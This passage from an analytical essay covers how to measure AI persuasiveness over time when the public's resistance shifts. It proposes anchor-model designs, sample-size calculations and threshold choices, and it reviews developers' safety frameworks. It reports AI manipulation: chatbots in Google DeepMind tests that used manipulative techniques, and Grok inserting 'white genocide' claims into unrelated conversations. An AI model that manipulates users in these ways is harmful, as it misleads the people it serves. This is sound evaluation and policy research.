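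The trial can't show whether people are warier now than they were when spam was new. Everyone in it worked for an organisation that required yearly security training, and most had presumably used email for years, so they may have learned a great deal before the study began. Still, nearly a third of them clicked on the email about vacation policy.

### Chatbots are not spam

Filters can block spam aggressively because hardly anyone wants it. But people want a chatbot's answers, and a persuasive reply may contain the same facts as a helpful one. A filter strict enough to stop AI persuasion would also remove much of the information people had asked for, and Graham considers blocking wanted text a worse mistake than letting spam through.

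Email providers also have good reason to fight spam, because it annoys their customers and usually brings in no revenue. A chatbot company that wanted to influence its users would control both the messages and any filter on them.

Spam's low response rates are also a poor guide to how people respond in a conversation. Most recipients only glance at a spam email, if they see it at all. Someone who asks a chatbot a question reads the answer, can ask for more, and may have found the chatbot reliable many times before.

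The comparison with spam works best for AI messages that arrive uninvited, such as the campaign texts that only 1–2% of voters answered. If phone companies blocked 90% of those texts, the texts' total influence on voters would fall by about 90%, but people who start conversations with an AI themselves would be no better protected.

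## How could a test separate audience change from model change?

To tell whether the model or the audience has changed, researchers have to retest something that stayed the same. It is most useful to test an old model and some old human-written messages on new people alongside each new model. If the old model's score falls, improvements or faults in newer models can't be the reason.

### Lessons from school tests

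When a persuasion benchmark tests a new model on a new sample of people, a change in the average score could come from the model, the people, or both. School testing had the same problem long before AI. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, imagines a 40-question test on which the average score rises from 27 one year to 30 another year, with different questions each year. The second group of students may have been better, their questions may have been easier, or both, and the averages alone can't show which.

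To adjust scores for differences in test difficulty, which is called equating, test makers often use questions that appear in both tests. In another of Kolen's examples, two groups take different 100-question tests that share 20 questions. The first group averages 72 overall and gets 65% of the shared questions right, while the second averages 77 and gets 75% right. The second group looks about 10 points stronger on the shared questions but scored only 5 points higher overall, so its test was probably harder. Kolen warns that this is a simplification and that a full analysis could reverse the answer.

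Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists this design as "nonequivalent groups with anchor test". In a persuasion benchmark, an anchor is a model or message that researchers keep unchanged and retest at intervals. In each round, software would randomly assign new participants to one of four groups:

- a control conversation about a neutral topic
- a conversation with the anchor model, under its original instructions
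- the original human-written messages
- a conversation with the new model

Random assignment makes the groups within a round alike on average, so the new model's score can be compared with the anchor's without adjusting for differences between groups. The change in the anchor's score between rounds estimates audience drift, the change over time in how people respond to the same model.

Researchers may want to drop the old groups to save money. Chen, Kalla and Le left the human advertisement out of their November 2025 experiment because AI had already beaten it and they had earlier estimates of its effect. That was reasonable for comparing models, but it removed the group that could have shown whether people were becoming harder to persuade in general.

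### A two-year example

Suppose a model scores 12 points in 2026. In 2028, researchers test it again along with a new model and the human-written messages.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest model at the time | 12 | 12 |
| Unchanged 2026 model | 12 | 9 |
| Human messages, if people discount only AI more | 8 | 8 |
| Human messages, if people are more sceptical in general | 8 | 6 |

The first row is what a developer would normally publish, and it shows no progress because the changes in the model and the audience cancel out. With the same audience, the new model beats the old one by 12 to 9, so it is a third more persuasive.

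The human messages help to explain the old model's drop from 12 to 9. If they still score 8, the drop is specific to AI. If they fall to 6, they have lost a quarter of their effect, just as the old model has, and people have probably become more sceptical of persuasion in general. If they score 7, general scepticism has removed an eighth of the effect, and the AI has lost a further 14% of what remained (1 − 0.75 / 0.875).

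Readers sometimes mistake human writing for AI, so growing distrust of AI could lower the human messages' score too. To check, researchers could truthfully tell half the readers of the human messages that a person wrote them. They should also include a saved AI-written message of the same length as the human one. Otherwise they would be comparing AI conversations with human messages, and a drop in the AI's score might only mean that people had grown tired of long chats.

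### When the discount is not equal

The new model's lead of a third is a fact about the 2028 audience. Working out what it would have scored in 2026 requires an assumption. If the discount removes the same proportion of both models' effects, the answer is

$$12 \times \frac{12}{9} = 16 \text{ points}$$

If the audience instead takes 3 points off every model, the answer is 15.

Neither answer is right if people discount the two models differently. Readers may have learned to recognise the old model's style but not the new one's. If they discount the old model by 25% and the new one by only 10%, the new model would have scored 12 / 0.9, or 13.3, in 2026. Most of its lead in 2028 would then come from being unfamiliar, which may not last. If people instead use the new model every day and discount it by 40%, it would have scored 12 / 0.6, or 20, in 2026.

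A second anchor, ideally from a different company and with a different style, would help test the assumption. Kolen recommends a similar check for school tests, using two sets of shared questions to link a test to two earlier ones. If both anchors lose about 25% of their effect, a single correction is plausible. If one loses 25% and the other 5%, researchers should report the 2028 comparison and omit the 2026 estimate.

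The same prompt can also affect models differently. In Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment, a prompt to use information lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose slightly, from 18.5 to 19.2. A new model that has to use the anchor's prompt may therefore look weaker than it is. Researchers could test it once with that prompt and once with the prompt that suits it best.

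Each round also needs its own control group. Medical researchers have studied this in platform trials, which add new treatments while the trial is running and sometimes reuse patients from earlier control groups. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2021), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, show that a common way of doing this gives unbiased results if time affects every group equally. Audience drift breaks that condition, because it changes how people respond to persuasion but not how they respond to a neutral chat. Applied to a benchmark, their formula becomes

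$$\text{estimate} = E_{\text{new, 2028}} + \rho\,(E_{\text{anchor, 2026}} - E_{\text{anchor, 2028}})$$

where each $E$ is an effect measured against that year's controls and $\rho$ is the weight on the old controls. If the anchor and control groups are all the same size, $\rho$ is 0.25. The new model's estimated effect in 2028 would be 12 + 0.25 × (12 − 9), or 12.75, when the true figure is 12.

### What else changes in two years

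Companies withdraw old models, and they can change the software around a model accessed online. An open-weight model is a safer anchor because researchers can download its files and run it on their own computers. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran ten of their fifteen models this way. Saved messages last even longer, but they can't replace an anchor that holds conversations because their text is fixed.

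Arguments also go out of date. A message from 2026 may quote a minimum wage that has since changed, and a model from 2026 won't know what has happened since its training ended. Either could make the anchor less persuasive to people who are no more resistant than before. Updating the message would spoil the comparison, so it is better to start with several topics on which the facts change slowly.

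Changes to a test can distort comparisons over time. Reading scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests American students, appeared to drop steeply between 1984 and 1986. Zwick (1992) attributes part of the drop to changes in the order and context of the questions. Education Week (1990) quotes the official report's advice: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The report also recommended using new questions to measure long-term trends only after they had appeared in two assessments in a row. A persuasion benchmark could introduce new topics the same way, running them alongside the old ones for two rounds before using them to measure change. The pay, the website, the length of the conversation and the order of the questions should stay the same.

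The anchor should also cover the same mix of topics as the full benchmark. Kolen describes two groups of students who both score 75% on a test with equal numbers of two types of question. If three-quarters of the shared questions are of one type, the groups appear to be 5 points apart. Similarly, if people had grown wary of AI on health but not on politics, an anchor made up mostly of health arguments could misstate how much the audience had changed.

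Survey panels gain and lose members, and researchers usually correct for this by reweighting the new sample to resemble the old one. That works for age or party, but reweighting for familiarity with AI could hide a real change in the audience. Suppose the anchor moves people who know AI well by 8 points and everyone else by 14. If the share who know AI well rises from a third of the sample in 2026 to five-sixths in 2028, the score falls from 12 to 9. Reweighting the 2028 sample back to one-third returns the score to 12, even though the audience has become harder to persuade. Researchers should publish the score with and without this adjustment. If the panel has become familiar with AI faster than the public has, they can weight the panel to match a national survey from the same year.

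Repeat participants are another problem because they may learn from the benchmark itself. In three of their four studies, Hackenburg and colleagues let people have several conversations, but they adjusted for the number of earlier ones and found that AI's lead over humans also held in people's first sessions. That check is enough for comparing persuaders in the same study. To measure drift, researchers would do better to exclude anyone from an earlier round and ask the rest whether they have taken part in similar studies elsewhere.

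Finally, some participants may let an AI answer for them. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) call this "LLM pollution" and warn that it threatens online research on people. If a quarter of the 2028 participants did this and the chatbots' ratings never changed, the anchor's score would fall from 12 to 9 without anyone becoming more resistant. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the conversations, but an AI agent that can type into a web page could get around that.

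Someone who asks another chatbot to check the persuader's claims is a different case. If people also do this outside the test, it is a real defence, and a benchmark whose rules forbid it would miss a change in the audience.

### How many people would it take?

Drift is a difference between two differences, because each year's score already compares a persuaded group with a control group. The number of people needed in each of the four groups is

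$$n = \frac{4\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the drift to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's final ratings after correcting for their starting opinions. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80% chance of detecting the drift at the usual 5% significance threshold.

One of Hackenburg and colleagues' comparisons implies that $\sigma$ is about 21 points. With 1,081 conversations in one group and 1,396 in the other, the margin of error was about 1.65 points either way. Detecting a 3-point drift then takes

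$$n = \frac{4 \times 21^2 \times 2.8^2}{3^2} \approx 1{,}540$$

people per group, or about 6,150 over the two rounds. With 1,000 people per group, close to the number of conversations Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for with each type of human persuader, the chance of detecting the drift would be only about 60%. If $\sigma$ were 25 points, each group would need about 2,180 people.

Detecting a 3-point gap between two models in the same year takes about 770 people per group, fewer than detecting drift requires. A benchmark can therefore be large enough to rank models but too small to detect drift.

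The required sample grows quickly as the change gets smaller. A drop in the human messages' score from 8 to 6 would take about 3,460 people per group to detect. A weak anchor also requires a larger sample, because the same proportional loss is a smaller drop in points. If an old open-weight model scores only 6 and loses a quarter of its effect, the 1.5-point drop would take about 6,150 people per group to detect. The best anchor is therefore the most persuasive model that researchers can expect to keep running.

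More participants won't make up for too few topics. If the benchmark covers only the minimum wage and a recession changes how people think about pay, researchers with a very large sample will measure that change precisely and may mistake it for resistance to AI.

### Can simulated people replace the panel?

Using a frozen model as the persuadee would avoid many of these problems, but it is useful only if the model responds to persuasion roughly as people do. Most evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models don't.

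Pohl and colleagues compared six models with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments on three topics. They gave each model one participant's traits and starting opinion and asked it to predict the final opinion. For five of the six models, the errors showed no clear bias towards one side. But the typical error was 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale, and the models predicted more frequent but smaller opinion changes than the participants showed. When the models also had to generate the starting opinions, the simulations failed altogether.

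A persuasion benchmark has to measure the size of an effect, which is harder to simulate than individual answers. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from 59,508 participants, across 62 countries, in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. Three language models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions, but their estimates of the effects were off by about 9 points on average, compared with about 4 for the regressions. The errors were largest for behaviour. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases.

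These were small, older models, but other studies found similar problems. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models often got the direction of an effect right but did not consistently get its size right. Chen, Chen and Li compared models with ChangeMyView posters, and even the best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the posters only slightly. The models agreed with one another much more than with people, so agreement between two simulated audiences is weak evidence that either is realistic.

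A simulated persuadee's error depends on who is doing the persuading, so it doesn't cancel out when models are compared, as it would if the persuadee were always 9 points too easy to move. Moore and colleagues tested a "naive" persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. Out of six persuaders, it came first against one ordinary simulated persuadee and second against another, ahead of most of the leading models. In one conversation, repetition alone moved a simulated persuadee's belief from 3% to 92%. The researchers also built a persuadee that keeps track of several linked beliefs, and the naive persuader came last against it.

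Simulated audiences also differ greatly from one another. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), the same persuasion method succeeded 37% of the time on one benchmark and 89–100% on three others. Automated judges may also differ from people in which messages they favour. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), 25 AI researchers favoured emotionally resonant messages, while the models favoured structured logic.

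Some results are more encouraging. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) built simulated people from participants' own descriptions of themselves, and the persuader scored about as well with them as with the participants. But a model gave those scores, so they don't show that the two audiences changed their minds equally. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced their simulated persuadee in two tests, the model rankings before and after correlated at 0.77 and 0.83.

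Simulated persuadees may therefore be good enough to pick out which models to test on people. They can't replace the human anchor groups, because a simulation that doesn't match people in 2026 can't serve as a baseline for measuring how people have changed by 2028.

### What to record in every round

The anchor can show that the audience has changed, but researchers need other information to work out why. In each round, they should record:

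- How often people use AI and what they use it for. This belongs in a separate survey some days earlier, because questions about AI just before the conversation could put people on guard.
- Whether people have had any lessons about AI persuasion, such as Fan and colleagues' tutorial.
- Whether people thought their partner was an AI and whether they suspected it of trying to persuade them. Researchers should ask after the final rating and limit each person to one conversation, so that the question can't affect a later one.
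- How many people dropped out of each group, how often each model refused to argue, and whether participants used another AI during the study.

People's reports of what they suspected may be unreliable, so each round should also tell one group beforehand that the AI has instructions to persuade them. In earlier experiments, this kind of notice roughly halved the persuasive effect. If the anchor scores 12 without the notice in 2026, it might score 6 with the notice.

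Suppose the score without the notice falls to 9 in 2028. If the score with the notice is still 6, people are probably suspecting the AI's intent more often without being told. If the score with the notice falls to 4.5, the effect has shrunk by a quarter in both groups, and greater suspicion can't easily explain the drop among people who already knew the AI's intent. They may have become better at arguing back, or may give less weight to anything an AI tells them.

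The ordinary score could also stay at 12 while the score with the notice falls from 6 to 4. That would mean people had become better at resisting an AI they know is trying to persuade them, but no better at noticing when an AI is trying to persuade them. A benchmark without the notice group would show no change.

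## What would audience drift do to safety thresholds?

Audience drift could move a model across a safety threshold even if the model doesn't change. These thresholds are levels of ability at which a developer's safety framework, its published rules for managing severe risks, requires further safeguards. A model could pass a test it would have failed two years earlier if the public has learned to resist AI persuasion in the meantime. It could also pass at release and then become more influential as people come to trust AI more.

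For now the problem is mostly hypothetical, because neither OpenAI's framework nor Google DeepMind's sets a score at which a model counts as too persuasive.

### What developers have committed to

In 2023, OpenAI included persuasion in the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The framework graded each risk from "low" to "critical". Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had reached "medium" on persuasion by the time OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

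The new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves close tracking for capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must also be plausible, measurable and new, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but didn't explain which criteria they failed. It promised to address persuasion in other ways, such as banning political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators rather than a core risk.

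OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. One of the four risks it covers is harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks the best answer may be "post-deployment monitoring, rather than model evaluations before deployment". No persuasion score automatically triggers safeguards under either document.

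European rules are one reason developers still assess manipulation. According to a summary by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires developers to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They judge how likely and severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is.

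The thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not persuasion. The company assesses harmful manipulation under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company tests.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

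Google DeepMind has come closest to setting a persuasion threshold. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The changes must also be likely to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale", where "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls this level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

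Before releasing a model that reached the level, the company would have to produce a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards had made the risk acceptable. The company also recommends protecting such a model's weights (the files needed to run it) from insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It argues against more expensive security, partly because manipulation does its harm slowly and partly because of "the viability of social defenses", so it is already relying on the public's ability to resist manipulation.

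Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people recruited through Prolific. In the test, 421 people talked with a chatbot that was told to win them over to a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments about the topic. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and the researchers also measured whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

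Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both beat the flashcards on most measures and did not differ significantly from each other. Neither came near the alert threshold, which the company sets somewhat below the level itself. The company did not publish the threshold's value, so outsiders can't work out how much drift would cross it.

The test was also too small to rule out that the newer model was more persuasive. If opinions varied as much as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, even a test with 421 people per model could reliably detect only a gap of about four points or more. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, but the company saw no evidence that this made it more effective.

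*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extended this work to public policy, finance and health, with participants in the UK, the US and India. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants. The AI was least effective on health, and success in one domain did not predict success in another. Google DeepMind published the materials needed to run the studies, so other researchers could repeat them in later years to look for drift, as long as they could still use the same model.

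### The same drop against different thresholds

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 12 points, and a model scores 14 when nobody discounts what it says. Two years later, 40% of people discount it by 48%, the average reduction in Orchinik and Rand's experiments with warnings. The score is now

$$14 \times (1 - 0.4 \times 0.48) \approx 11.3$$

The model has dropped below the threshold even though its ability hasn't changed. It would have crossed it once 30% of people applied the discount.

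A safety margin would delay this. Google DeepMind takes extra precautions if it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, and OpenAI has done the same with its own thresholds. With a margin of error of 1.65 points, as in one of Hackenburg and colleagues' comparisons, a score of 11.3 is consistent with a true effect of almost 13, so a cautious developer would still treat the model as too persuasive. The developer couldn't rule that out until the score fell to about 10.3, which would take 54% of people applying the discount.

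A threshold can also compare AI with humans. Linch sorts persuasive ability into four tiers: the median human, the median professional, the best humans, and superhuman persuasion. Audience drift affects this kind of threshold differently depending on whom people have learned to distrust. In the table, human persuaders start with an effect of 8 points.

| | Before drift | People discount only AI | People discount all persuasion equally |
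|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect (points) | 14 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Human persuaders' effect (points) | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |
| AI's effect as a multiple of humans' | 1.75 | 1.41 | 1.75 |
| AI's lead over humans (points) | 6 | 3.3 | 4.8 |

The model would still exceed a threshold of 1.5 times the human effect if people had become sceptical of all persuasion, but not if they had become sceptical only of AI. It would fall below a threshold of a five-point lead over humans in both cases. Regulators who want to compare AI with humans therefore need to choose between a ratio and a difference, even though the two may look interchangeable at first.

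Google DeepMind similarly compares its chatbot with flashcards. It reports an odds ratio, which is the odds of a response in the chatbot group divided by the odds in the flashcard group. If 40% of the chatbot group and 25% of the flashcard group sign a petition, the odds are 0.4/0.6 and 0.25/0.75, and the ratio is 2. If general scepticism halves the odds in both groups, 25% and 14% sign, and the ratio is still 2. If people resist only the chatbot, so that 32.5% of that group sign and the flashcard group stays at 25%, the ratio falls to 1.4.

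Human persuaders can change too, which further complicates comparisons with them. If canvassers start using AI to draft their messages, their scores will probably rise. The AI's lead would then shrink even if it persuaded people as well as ever.

Thresholds based on expected harm depend on factors beyond the benchmark score, such as how many people a campaign reaches. A rough measure of harm is the number of people who have a persuasive conversation multiplied by the average effect. A campaign that reaches 100,000 people with an effect of 14 points produces 1.4 million points of opinion change. If the effect falls to 11.3 points but the campaign reaches 200,000 people, the total is about 2.3 million. By this measure, harm rises by about 60% even though the benchmark score falls by a fifth. Real harm won't follow this formula exactly, because a small shift in a close election can matter more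 than a large one in a safe seat.

### Why today's audience might be the right one

If a threshold is meant to prevent harm, it makes sense to test a model on the people it could harm now. Google DeepMind's definition supports this view because it refers to expected harm. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, the company said its new methods more directly assess the harm a model might add in the real world, rather than focusing mainly on its capability in isolation.

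That change has already affected an assessment outside persuasion. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The later Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the revised framework, which the company considers better calibrated to real harm.

A safeguard that stops a model from writing one-sided arguments also makes it less useful to a student preparing for a debate or a charity writing an appeal. If the public has become hard to manipulate, that safeguard prevents little harm. Similarly, there would be little point in restricting a model because it could break into computers running software from 2005, since almost everyone has updated theirs.

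A fixed audience would also become less relevant every year. By 2040, a threshold tied to the public of 2026 would depend on how people with only a few years' experience of chatbots might have responded, even though few such people would be left to protect.

OpenAI's criteria support the same conclusion. The company closely tracks a risk only if the harm is immediate or has no feasible remedy. If people can learn to resist AI persuasion within a few years, that learning is a remedy, and a score that falls as they learn is useful evidence of how much danger remains.

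### Why the audience might need to stay constant

Google DeepMind defines its critical levels as those at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Public wariness is in effect a mitigation, like a filter or a ban on certain uses. The company first assesses the risk from the model itself, then the risk that remains after safeguards. If public resistance lowers the score in the first step, the company may never reach the second step, where it would have to assess how reliable that resistance is.

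The company also risks counting the same protection twice. It has already cited social defenses as a reason for recommending less expensive security. If those defenses also lower the test score, a model is less likely to reach the level and gets less security if it does.

OpenAI uses fixed baselines in its thresholds for other risks. For biology, it compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. For AI research, it compares the model's contribution with what its own researchers could do in 2024. A persuasion threshold tied to the public of 2026 would likewise keep gradual changes in the world from hiding a gain in the model's ability.

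An average score also makes public resistance look more dependable than it is. In the example, the score fell to 11.3, but 60% of people still moved by the full 14 points. They might be concentrated in a country where chatbots arrived late, or among people who never read the news stories that made others wary. A test on British or American volunteers could miss them entirely.

Audiences may also lose their resistance. Suspicion caused by a chatbot scandal could fade once the story left the news, and nobody yet knows how long the effect of a warning lasts. If people became less wary, a company could tighten the safeguards on a chatbot it still controlled, but a developer that had published a model's weights because the public was wary could not recall the copies people had downloaded.

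Average resistance matters even less when an attacker needs to persuade only one person, such as an employee with access to a bank's payment system. Suppose each of 20 employees has a 10% chance of giving in, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

If resistance halves each person's chance of being persuaded, from 10% to 5%, the public's average score also halves, but the attacker's chance of robbing the bank falls only to 64%.

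The weakness of this position is that persuasive ability can't be measured without an audience, and any choice of audience is partly arbitrary. People in 2026 already had several years' experience of chatbots, so their responses don't measure "pure" ability any better than those of people in 2022 or 2030. Researchers also can't test later models on the 2026 audience. They would have to estimate its response from how people respond to an unchanged anchor model, which works only if people discount the old and new models by about the same proportion.

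The two positions conflict less if developers use them at different steps. They could use a score adjusted to a constant audience to decide whether a model needs a closer look, then use evidence about today's public to help decide which safeguards it needs. An unnecessary look would take some extra research and perhaps cause a delay, but that seems better than overlooking a very persuasive model. If a release can't be reversed, developers should probably give the constant-audience score more weight when choosing safeguards too.

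### If trust grows

If audiences instead became easier to persuade, a test at release would understate a model's later risk. Suppose one scores 11 against the threshold of 12, and growing trust then raises its effect by 15%. It would now score 12.65, but nobody would know without retesting it.

Google DeepMind's rules might not require that test. After a model's first release, the company carries out another full assessment if a later version has important new capabilities or performs much better, and if this could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. A change in the public doesn't meet those conditions. But the company promises to learn from monitoring after release and may update its risk assessments as a result, so it could still respond if it noticed the change.

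Upward drift also reverses the usual effect of the two positions. Testing on today's audience would include the increase from 11 to 12.65, while adjusting to the original audience would remove it and leave the model below the threshold. Someone who favours a constant audience out of caution would therefore get the less cautious result. Using the higher of the two scores would avoid this but would produce more false alarms.

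Benchmarks may also understate the influence of chatbots that people know well. Velez and colleagues point out that participants in most persuasion experiments talk with an unfamiliar chatbot, while people in ordinary life use one they know, which may remember earlier conversations. Familiarity could make a chatbot more persuasive, although their experiment found little sign that greater trust led to more persuasion. If more people use chatbots with long memories, tests with unfamiliar ones will become less typical of real use.

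Developers can also change a chatbot after its release test. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Velez and colleagues cite this episode as an example of what people fear. Google DeepMind's manipulation level wouldn't clearly cover a developer that set out to influence its own users, because the company places that level under misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors".

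### Retesting after release

The most direct response to drift is to retest released models on a schedule. Google DeepMind already reviews its framework at least once a year and could repeat its persuasion tests at the same time. It would need much larger samples than the Gemini 3 Pro study used, because detecting a drift of three points takes about 6,150 people across two rounds.

Monitoring after release, OpenAI's preferred method, can reveal that someone is using a model to run fake accounts, and it could catch attacks that no benchmark tested for. But a company usually can't tell from conversation logs whether readers changed their minds, or whether the same message would have worked better a year earlier. If it relied on monitoring alone, it could count attempts at manipulation without knowing whether the public was becoming easier to manipulate.

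If retesting shows that the anchor model's effect has fallen, a regulator can lower the threshold by the same proportion instead of adjusting the score. In the example, the anchor's effect would fall by 19.2%, so the threshold would drop from 12 points to 9.7. The model, which scores 11.3, would then exceed the threshold, as it would have with the original audience.

### Reporting the least resistant groups

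Developers could also report the effect on the people who resist least. In the example, that effect would be 14 points, so the model would stay over the threshold no matter how many other people learned to resist it. Developers could report each topic separately too, because King found that success in one domain didn't predict success in another.

The highest of several estimates tends to be too high by chance. Suppose a model moves everyone by 11.3 points, and researchers divide the sample into ten groups, each with 200 people who talk with the AI and 200 controls. Each group's estimate would have a standard error of about 2.1 points if opinions varied as much as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The highest of the ten estimates would average about 14.5 points, well over the threshold, even though no group was easier to persuade.

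Researchers can reduce this problem by naming a few groups in advance and confirming any high result with new participants. They should choose groups that they have real reason to worry about, such as people who have little experience with AI or who recently moved to a country where people know the chatbot's brand but not its reputation. But a group that is easy to persuade may also be hard to recruit, and a paid panel will contain few people who rarely go online.

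### Pairing scores with exposure

Developers could also publish each score with an estimate of how many people have persuasive conversations with the model. A model that moves people by 14 points but has such conversations with only 1% of its users each month shifts average opinion among all its users by 0.14 points. One that moves people by 9 points and reaches 10% of its users shifts it by 0.9 points. Only the first model would exceed a score threshold set between 9 and 14 points, even though it has less influence overall.

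Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Even their covert chatbot, which had 92,308 conversations with its group, would have needed another 11 weeks to reach as many people if they hadn't changed the service to encourage talk about economics.

But exposure is hard to estimate before release, when a developer has to decide which safeguards to use. It can also change faster than people's resistance does. A company could put a chatbot on every phone it sells, or a campaign could pay people to talk with one. Only the developer has complete records of how people use its chatbot, so outsiders would have to trust its figures or persuade it to share the data.

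Exposure data would be little help in assessing an attacker who contacts a few carefully chosen people. Testing for that danger would require giving the AI several attempts to persuade someone with a strong reason to refuse, which could mean manipulating participants about things they care about deeply. King writes that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs.
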